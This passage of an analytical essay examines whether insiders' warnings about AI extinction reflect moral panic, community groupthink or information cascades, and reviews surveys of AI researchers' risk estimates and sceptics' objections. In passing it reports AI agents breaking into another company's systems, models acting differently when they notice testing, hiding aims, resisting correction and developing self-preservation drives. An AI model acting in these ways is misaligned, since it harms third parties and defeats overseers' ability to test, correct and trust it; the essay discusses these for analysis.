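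They are right about the contradiction, and that makers did not usually raise the alarm in past panics. It is less clear that the chief executives are leading the alarm. If they were, it should have started with them and faded when they lost interest. But the argument came from outside theorists, and employees began to resign and complain just when Altman and Amodei had gone quieter. Amodei spoke up again in January 2026, but his September call to slow down came after the staff letter and Coxon's resignation.

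Luccioni and LaCroix give six headlines as examples of how the media present future catastrophe. Only two name a company or its chief. One is about Anthropic's prospectus, which the law required, and the other is a newspaper opinion piece about Altman. Another headline attributes the warning to researchers, and the remaining three name nobody. Six headlines are far too few to show who leads the alarm, but they are strange examples to choose for a paper that blames the chief executives.

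Calling the alarm a "panic" also implies that the danger is exaggerated, which Luccioni and LaCroix assume without showing. They call the feared machine fictional and say superintelligence may never exist, but they don't examine the technical reasons that Hinton or Hubinger give. If the danger were real, one would also expect people who run AI companies to warn about it, keep building because their rivals do, and ask for money. The pattern that Luccioni and LaCroix describe therefore fits a manufactured panic and a real emergency about equally well. It is a fair description of executives, but not of the employees, academics or theorists, who have mostly asked for limits on the companies. It also leaves out the many executives, Zuckerberg among them, who spent years calling the fear overblown.

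Their best argument is about responsibility, and it holds whether or not anyone is sincere. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, much of the discussion was about rogue machines. Luccioni and LaCroix see a firm that failed to secure its own software, and think it should face the same rules on negligence, product safety and cybersecurity as any other business. LeCun has similarly blamed poor engineering. Hubinger could agree with these critics and still be afraid, since a company that can't contain today's agents is unlikely to do better with stronger ones. But the more a disaster sounds like an act of nature, the easier it is for a company to argue that it should not have to pay. OpenAI had backed the Illinois liability bill three months before the attack.

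## The case that the warnings are a social process among technologists

Some observers think the AI insiders who warn about the technology sincerely share a mistaken belief, which they picked up from their colleagues, their reading and the mood of the times. This is the kindest way to doubt them, because it accuses nobody of lying or of trying to sell anything.

### Who drives a panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who drew up the checklist of five marks, also compared three explanations of where panics come from. In their grassroots model, panic grows out of anxiety that ordinary people already feel about a real or imagined threat. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group stirs up fear about an issue it knows is exaggerated, to distract people from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group model, the pressure comes from "the middle rungs of power and status", where people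 feel moral issues most keenly. According to Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought elites played a marginal part and that the most effective panics combined popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

Alarm over missing children in America grew after a stranger abducted and murdered Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981. His parents became prominent activists, and doctors, campaigners and officials joined them. They claimed that 1.5 million American children went missing every year. Federal laws of 1982 and 1984 set up a national system for recording missing persons and a national centre for missing children. Journalists began to challenge the figures in 1985, and interest declined.

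For most of its history, the extinction alarm had people promoting it but little public concern behind it. Yudkowsky was writing about it in the 2000s, when few people outside some mailing lists and websites had heard of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that AI safety insiders condemned but some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated. It suggests that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition". Plenty of people were angry about AI, but often because of jobs or electricity bills. The grassroots model therefore does not explain well how the alarm began, though it helps explain why the alarm spread in 2026.

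The elite-engineered model requires an elite that knows the danger is exaggerated. Executives are the only real candidates, and their lobbying and share filings don't look like those of people stoking a fear they privately dismiss. Stuart Hall and colleagues proposed a subtler version of the model, based on the British alarm about mugging in 1972–73. In a passage that Garland quotes, they describe police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors who seem to talk "with one voice". Reporters depend on such officials for news, put their views into everyday language, and present the coverage as public opinion.

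Some of this applies to AI. Reporters can't inspect an unreleased model, so they depend on insiders to tell them what it does. But the insiders disagree with one another, and so do the authorities. President Trump opposes a slowdown, Jensen Huang plays down the danger, and editors can easily reach a famous scientist who disagrees with Hinton, Yann LeCun.

The interest-group model fits best. Most of the people who pushed the alarm forward, such as staff researchers, academics and the heads of small non-profits, have more power than the public and less than the executives. Public alarm also brings money and standing to people who study AI safety. They can still be sincere, since people often believe in the importance of their own work. But the model doesn't easily explain why many of them ask for limits on the industry that pays them.

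### Two kinds of insider

Joel Best uses "insider claims-maker" for someone with ready access to policymakers, whether or not that person knows how the technology works. *Claimsmakers and their Audiences*, a university textbook chapter that draws on Best, explains that experts are usually political insiders because lawmakers consult them, while activists are usually outsiders who need journalists to carry their claims.

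| Speaker | First-hand technical knowledge | Access to policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| The founders of the Parents Music Resource Center, 1985 | No | Yes, through their husbands |
| Megan Garcia, whose son died after using a chatbot | No | Gained after she sued the maker |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes; he chaired a European Commission working group on AI |
| Jacob Coxon | Yes | Gained after his post spread |

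Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give other examples of political access. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, less than four months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The centre also helped draft California's SB 1047. Bareis et al. credit Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the extinction agenda into American policymaking, which is strange, since he wrote one of the best-known essays against it. Access explains how a claim reaches a parliament, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true or false. Access can also be lost, as Anthropic found in 2026 when the Trump administration turned against it.

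A researcher who studied the campaign against fracking in Illinois found that activists looked for allies with credentials because people trust experts more. She summarises the tactic as "Got a doctor to deliver the news? Excellent!" AI insiders don't need to recruit an expert, because they can be both the expert and the activist.

Whether technologists who warn about AI are moral entrepreneurs depends on what they ask for. Becker's crusading reformer usually wants to stop what other people are doing, whereas AI researchers began by writing rules for themselves. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes their January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico to promote safe development and a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, which produced principles that several thousand researchers signed. By 2020 the profession had also contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies.

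Best's work on missing children gives a way to sort the later warnings. He found that a full claim has grounds that describe the problem, warrants that explain why action is urgent, and prescriptions that set out what people should do. Coxon's thread had all three. He wrote that AI could kill everyone, that this might happen within the decade, and that lab researchers should demand different conditions, perhaps including a temporary ban on improving models. That makes him a moral entrepreneur. Evan Hubinger replied with the odds and admitted that Anthropic had no plan, but he left the remedy to others, so in that post he was only a claims-maker.

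The folk devils are unusual too. Coxon was attacking his own employers after three years of doing the work he now wanted to restrict, whereas Wertham had never worked for EC when he attacked its comics. The label "moral entrepreneur" also fits the people who campaigned to abolish slavery, so it doesn't imply that a campaign is misguided.

### When an explanation is also an objection

Sociologists who study social problems call every assertion a "claim", whoever makes it. *Making Sense of Social Problems* (Best and Harris, 2013) explains that the word implies neither belief nor disbelief. A researcher who wants to decide which claims are true has to use another method. So a sociologist could describe perfectly how the fear of extinction spread without showing that it is mistaken.

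Sometimes, though, the history of a belief is a reason to discount it. Suppose a girl believes that the Earth goes round the Sun because her teacher told her, and that her town has the best football team in the country because her father told her. Both beliefs have social causes. But if astronomers had found the opposite, the teacher would have taught that instead, whereas her father would have praised the team however badly it played. Anyone who learns this should discount what the girl says about football but not what she says about astronomy.

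The testimony of AI insiders therefore loses its value if they would have believed the same thing had it been false. A social explanation matters to the extent that it raises the chance of an insider warning about a danger that does not exist, which was 0.2 in the earlier example. It does not affect the insiders' arguments, which anyone can assess without trusting them, and the warnings might still be true.

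### A close community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", roughly a network of people who share ideas about what is true and how to find out. Its members came together around the ideas of existential risk, AI safety itself, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

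The community spreads these ideas through career advice and web forums that steer newcomers towards the field, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and prizes from funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the concerns raised in the study as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike, and a great deal of political influence for such a small group.

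The network is small. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, names only four grantmakers. One is the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets its money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

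People move among the same few organisations. Jan Leike and Coxon both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research institute called ARC, and has now joined OpenAI's board. Even the outside inspectors come from this circle. METR, whose researchers have employee-level access to Anthropic, began as a project inside ARC.

Specialists in most small fields know each other and apply to the same funders, so none of this is sinister. But a person who reads the forums and finds the argument that AI could cause human extinction convincing is more likely to seek career advice, get a grant and take a job on a safety team than someone who finds it silly. Because of this selection, after some years nearly everyone on the team is worried, and would be whether or not the danger was real. Much of the agreement among safety researchers is therefore poor evidence of danger.

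Transformer suggests that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, the researchers escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who don't share the group's assumptions. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 contributions on AI and existential risk to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Even in these papers, they found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Several papers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious, and one predicted that it would acquire motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

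The insiders' fears would be poorly founded if they rested on those papers, but Bostrom's argument requires only a capable machine with the wrong goal, not a conscious one. Bareis and colleagues also note that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate the debate. Their sample therefore leaves out most of what the insiders read and write, and their search was done well before the hacking incidents of 2026. The review is good evidence that the academic literature was weak, but much weaker evidence about what people inside the companies know.

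The community has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 its largest private funder, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than the funder thought. Sects don't usually do this, although the funder also chose the judges. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a stronger remedy: requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose how others tried to break their results, so that outsiders can check the claims.

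Most of this objection doesn't apply to Hinton, because he came to his view late, after a career in university and industrial research. Sceptics are under social pressure too, since they also have colleagues, funders and reputations. An engineer in Andreessen's circle would lose standing if he said he was afraid of AI. Social pressure is least likely to explain the views of people who changed their minds against the opinion of their friends, in either direction.

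### A secular end of the world

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that popular books by Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, the present world is corrupt, a decisive break is near, and the faithful will then live in a perfect world with purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the break is the arrival of machines smarter than people, and the new bodies are computers that will hold human minds. Geraci argued that such promises also brought money and prestige to AI research.

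The people in Geraci's book mostly looked forward to the future they predicted, so applying the book's argument to the insiders' warnings means keeping the prediction of a transformed world but expecting a bad outcome instead of a good one. Bill Joy did more or less that after his conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. Some later insiders hold both the hope and the fear. Amodei has written a long essay about how wonderful the world after powerful AI might be, and others about the catastrophe that might come instead.

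Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, list "quasi-religious rhetoric" about godlike technology and approaching "end times" among the signs of an AI panic. They write for think tanks that oppose heavy regulation, though they accept that some of the dangers are real and that calling a reaction a "technopanic" doesn't make the technology harmless. They easily find examples of such rhetoric, but these include a newspaper columnist, a magazine editor and a historian, along with a *Time* cover about the end of humanity. They also blame news outlets for trying to outdo each other's headlines, so some of the religious language in the AI debate evidently came from the press.

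The comparison explains the overall shape of the story better than its details. A person brought up on the Book of Revelation might find it natural to expect a sudden break, a final test and either paradise or ruin. But that upbringing wouldn't lead anyone to report that a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. Unlike prophets, who tend to be certain, most of the insiders give odds, and they want their prediction to be wrong.

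Someone who was sure of a coming transformation before there was any evidence of one would quite possibly have believed in it regardless. This is less clear for people whose opinions have changed with events. Amodei, for instance, refused to support a pause in 2023 but called for a slowdown in 2026, after the July hacking incident. A belief inherited from religious culture would presumably have been there all along. The 400 scientists who called for an international body in October came from 34 countries. Jewish and Christian ideas don't as easily explain the views of those who grew up with neither, though people can pick up stories from films as well as from scripture.

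As with prophecies, it is hard to tell when the insiders' forecasts have failed. If people are still alive in 2030, Coxon can correctly point out that he gave only a 10% chance of extinction, and we would have learned little about whether his forecast was good.

### Panics after upheavals

Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, thinks people periodically become convinced that humanity is about to end, often after scientific upheaval. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares the 2020s with the 1920s, when people also feared a world-ending war and a robot takeover. The modern worries he has in mind include AI, climate change, Covid-19, falling birth rates and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to a summary by Carmona (2024).

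Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", opened in Prague in 1921 and ends with robots having killed every human but one. The parallel with today's AI warnings suggests that people who live through war, disease and rapid invention become ready to hear that the end is near, and that AI is only the latest thing they fear.

The panic of the 1920s included at least one fear that deserved attention. In a 1924 essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether somebody might invent a bomb no bigger than an orange that could destroy a town. He had the size wrong, but twenty-one years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. People who dismissed his fear as a symptom of the times would have dismissed it for a bad reason.

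Harper writes that the historical echo "doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis", and hopes it will help people tell old alarmism from real dangers. In a newsletter for The New York Times (2024), he warned that both fatalism and stubborn optimism can be self-fulfilling.

His theory explains the alarm of audiences better than that of insiders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had set out the extinction argument by 2014, before the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, or most people had seen a chatbot do anything impressive. The gloom of the 2020s can't have caused a belief that people already held. It could have made Hinton or Coxon more receptive to the argument, but nobody has shown that it did, so his theory weakens their testimony only a little.

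Harper also thinks that fears of extinction feed on the idea that people are violent, selfish and locked in a zero-sum fight for survival. The AI companies reason in much this way when they say they must build superintelligence first because somebody less responsible otherwise will. If Harper is right, an insider should be more suspicious of the belief that nobody will cooperate than of the belief that AI is dangerous, because believing that a race is inevitable makes it more likely.

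### How one warning reached 100 million people

Coxon's warning spread much further than earlier ones, but not because he was more important. Lichtenberg compared the reach of the resignation posts on X.

| Who resigned | When | Job | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Joint leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Safeguards researcher at Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
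| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic who had just moved to safety | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, though Leike was far more senior. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, while Coxon said that everyone might die, so Lichtenberg goes too far in calling the posts nearly identical. Still, Sharma's warning that the world was in peril was also strong, and it reached perhaps a hundredth of Coxon's audience seven months earlier.

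One explanation is an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in 1999. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each repetition makes others more likely to believe the claim and repeat it. People also repeat what their friends approve of and keep quiet about their doubts.

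A related idea, the information cascade, shows how even sensible people can copy each other. Suppose a thousand people decide in turn whether a claim is true. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and can see what the earlier people decided but not why. If the first two follow their hunches and say yes, a third person whose hunch is no should still say yes, because two hunches outweigh one. Everybody after that is in the same position. If the claim is false, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two will both be wrong and the other 998 will copy them, compared with a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that all thousand will say yes if it is true.

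The agreement of all thousand people is therefore no stronger evidence than the agreement of the first two. It is still some evidence, since it is more than twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Kuran and Sunstein's theory likewise allows that the warning that starts a cascade may be true. As Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

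The audience had also changed. Pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, at about the time Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already disliked the AI companies because of their electricity bills had a reason to share a post in which an employee called the companies reckless.

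The public had other worries about AI before Coxon wrote anything. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 2026), and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen 11 points in a year to 55% (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it, and that young adults had cooled most.

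The autumn polls dealt more directly with the insiders' fear. In a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought the pace too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

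Quinnipiac's autumn poll found that 73% feared for human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. We can't credit Coxon's post with the 73%, because the March figures come from different questions and so can't show how far opinion moved after it.

The two autumn figures together make it unlikely that the public is simply taking the executives' word about the danger. People may instead have believed the employees who left, or may find a disaster easier to imagine when they distrust the people in charge. Most of these respondents have never seen the evidence that insiders see. Because electricity bills are rising and the warnings are all over the media, a large share of them would probably have given the same answers even if the danger were imaginary. Their answers matter a great deal to a senator deciding how to vote, but they add almost nothing to what Hinton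 or Hubinger can tell anyone about AI systems.

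## What AI researchers as a whole believe

When Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, he was describing his colleagues at two companies, and several of them confirmed it. Tens of thousands of other people do research on AI, and most of them have never signed a letter or resigned in protest. Since 2016, survey teams have emailed thousands of these researchers to ask what they think. The results seem to conflict. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable, while in another, about 3% named extinction as their greatest worry.

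### The odds that researchers give

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% replied. It asked some of them how likely it was that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high odds. Each respondent answered two of four questions of this kind. Depending on the question, between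 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

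The median doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but much of the increase comes from respondents favoring round numbers. They answer 5% or 10% far more often than 7%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. Only 51% gave at least 10%, and the mean rose by about two points, so researchers' concern had grown but not doubled.

The best-known warners look fairly ordinary beside these figures. Hinton's 10% to 20% is close to the mean, and Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. About a quarter of the respondents gave odds at least as high as Amodei's 25%, though his figure covered a wider range of disasters. Evan Hubinger and the median researcher both say roughly 10%, but Hubinger is more alarmed because he was talking about the next ten years, while AI Impacts set no deadline.

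Respondents in 2024 thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Most of the danger they had in mind presumably comes after that, so they were not predicting that AI could kill everyone by 2030, as Coxon said the builders were.

Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey's question was narrower, and OpenAI's agents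 had broken into another company in the meantime. Opinion may well have moved, but comparing the two figures does not show by how much.

### Why only 3% put extinction first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking scientists for odds of this kind. They think this treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides their uncertainty and disagreement. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey. Of these, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Ananya Karanam did most of the work of sorting the answers into 51 categories.

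Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers about what worried respondents most, less than hype (5.1%). One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by careless or mistaken use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It had separate ones for aligning and controlling AI (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), AI that is unsafe in some unspecified way (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). Grouping all of these with extinction raises the share to 12%, or a little less because some answers had more than one label. That is about as large as malicious use, the biggest single category. But other worries can be grouped too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

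Even at 12%, the result is far from AI Impacts' figures, but the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as the main worry, because deepfakes already exist and extinction may never happen.

The AI Impacts respondents who gave the 10% median were more often concerned about misinformation than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

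Some respondents who gave a 10% chance of everybody dying probably didn't mean it literally, and may have meant "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". Others could mean the figure and still not rank extinction as their top worry, because people rank worries partly by what they can do about them and how soon they expect them, and most AI researchers don't work on preventing extinction. The surveys therefore support the fairly modest claim that about half of those who reply think the danger is too large to dismiss, and few of them think about it more than their other worries.

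### How wording moves the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts gave respondents different versions of its extinction question. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%. Another estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Respondents probably gave the second version higher odds because it described how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to picture.

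In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that all four versions of the question produced a median of at least 5%, and argues that the finding is therefore robust. That is a fair defence against the charge that one odd question produced the result. The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 was no bigger than the gap between two wordings in the same year.

Wording has a stranger effect when AI Impacts asks about dates. Researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move researchers' forecasts by half a century, the difference between 5% and 10% shouldn't be given much weight.

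The same percentage can refer to very different events. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave a figure of 10%. They were estimating the chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Amodei fears hijacked computers causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet that description even if nobody died.

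### Who did not reply

Nine out of ten researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not respond. If they would have answered much as the others did, their absence doesn't distort the results. But if researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to respond, the survey exaggerates how common that worry is, a problem statisticians call non-response bias.

Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited, and 340 of them would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If 15% of those 340 reply, and 7.5% of the other 660, the survey collects about 51 answers from worried researchers and 49 or 50 from the rest. The response rate is then 10% and the worried share of answers is about 51%, the same figures AI Impacts reported, although only 34% of those invited are worried.

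| How readily worried researchers reply, compared with the others | True share behind a survey result of 51% |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | About 68% |
| Equally readily | 51% |
| Twice as readily | About 34% |
| Three times as readily | About 26% |

The survey results alone don't show which row is right. There is some reason to suspect that the lower rows are closer, because critics of AI Impacts have said that its questions put them off. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. It also notes that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety.

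AI Impacts checked for this problem, and the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about observable differences, such as where people work, but AI Impacts couldn't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

An extreme case suggests how much self-selection can affect the results. When the Harvard study reused the question with the audience of a public event on AI and extinction, the median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers. The audience differed in other ways too, and answered more than two years later, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample.

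The UCL survey has the same weakness, and possibly a bias in the other direction. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 5.3% of those invited finished it. Many of its questions were about responsibility, regulation and the role of the public, which may have appealed to researchers who already cared about social effects. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into their results.

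### Whether sceptics know the arguments

People who worry about extinction from AI often suspect that their colleagues haven't heard the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this idea. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the name for Bostrom's point that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a machine with almost any goal.

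Only 21% knew that term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

The link is weak. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the idea of machine takeover silly are unlikely to read the literature on it. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers, about ten people at most, from the fellowship that funded his study. These researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

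Field also ran an experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about the future, including an extract from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents who read a warning became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect a good summary to have had a larger effect, although a few minutes of reading is not much exposure.

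He found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and thought we could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But many people held views from both clusters. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

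### Why some prominent researchers disagree

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Melanie Mitchell and Fei-Fei Li have all heard the arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain their views. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the chance of doom below 1%.

LeCun's main reason is that he doesn't think present systems will lead to human-level intelligence. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and called for urgent work on controlling machines smarter than people, LeCun replied that we would first need the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He thinks models that learn mostly from text don't understand the physical world and can't plan in it. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into a machine's objectives. Many researchers shared his doubts about the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members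 of Dietterich's association in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI, but it predates the systems of 2026. Since the July hacking incident, which LeCun blames on poor engineering, it has been harder to argue that there is nothing yet to control.

Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In December 2023 he described trying to get GPT-4 to wipe out humanity. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most of them. However he phrased the request, the model never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change. He has also argued that people already control things more powerful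 than any individual, such as companies and states, though imperfectly.

His experiment was reasonable for 2023, and it counts against the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence against the fear Coxon described, since a model that can tell it is being tested might refuse the command only for that reason. The comparison with companies is a better argument, but companies are made up of people, who need sleep and don't want to die.

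In 2019 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized the paperclip story, arguing that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would have the common sense to see that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. Bostrom's defenders reply that the machine would understand what people wanted but wouldn't care. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that understands human values will tend to share them. People often understand others' wishes and ignore them, so Mitchell's argument seems incomplete, but it's a good reason to be careful with stories in which a machine is both brilliant and stupid.

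Li, a Stanford professor who created the image collection that helped start the current boom in AI, told the *Guardian* in November 2023 that she respected Hinton's concerns but was more worried about disinformation, jobs and other risks that already existed. Of the four, she is probably closest to the typical respondent in the UCL survey.

Other critics raise practical difficulties, including Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a lethal virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse. Nate Soares replies that a self-improving AI might design life forms in an automated laboratory. His reply relies on a machine and a laboratory that don't exist yet, and it works only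 if superintelligence would remove the difficulties that biologists face every day, which is the point in dispute.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in the same article that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. This is a strong objection to giving extinction an exact percentage, and it also applies to LeCun's "below 1%". It is a weaker objection to the underlying claims, such as that models hide their aims or resist correction, because researchers can and do test those.

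LeCun, Ng and Li all have their own AI companies or funds, so they have a commercial interest in calming fears about AI, just as Amodei may have one in raising them. Mitchell has no such interest, and her doubts are as firm as theirs.

### How many insiders are alarmed

None of these surveys gives separate results for the frontier labs, the group Coxon was talking about. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few lab staff, because the labs now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

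In general, researchers in industry do not seem more afraid than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies put existential risk first. Field's industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were fewer than twenty of them. But "industry" includes people who use AI to sort parcels or detect bank fraud, so these findings are weak evidence of what people think inside a frontier lab such as Anthropic.

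The July letter on pacing AI development, which about 1,300 people signed, provides another rough measure. They were 13% of those in a position to sign if there were 10,000 such people, and 6.5% if there were 20,000. The total depends on whether one counts sales and legal staff as well as researchers, and on how one separates the AI teams at Google and Meta from the rest of each company. The letter was about pacing, not extinction, so the percentage doesn't measure fear.

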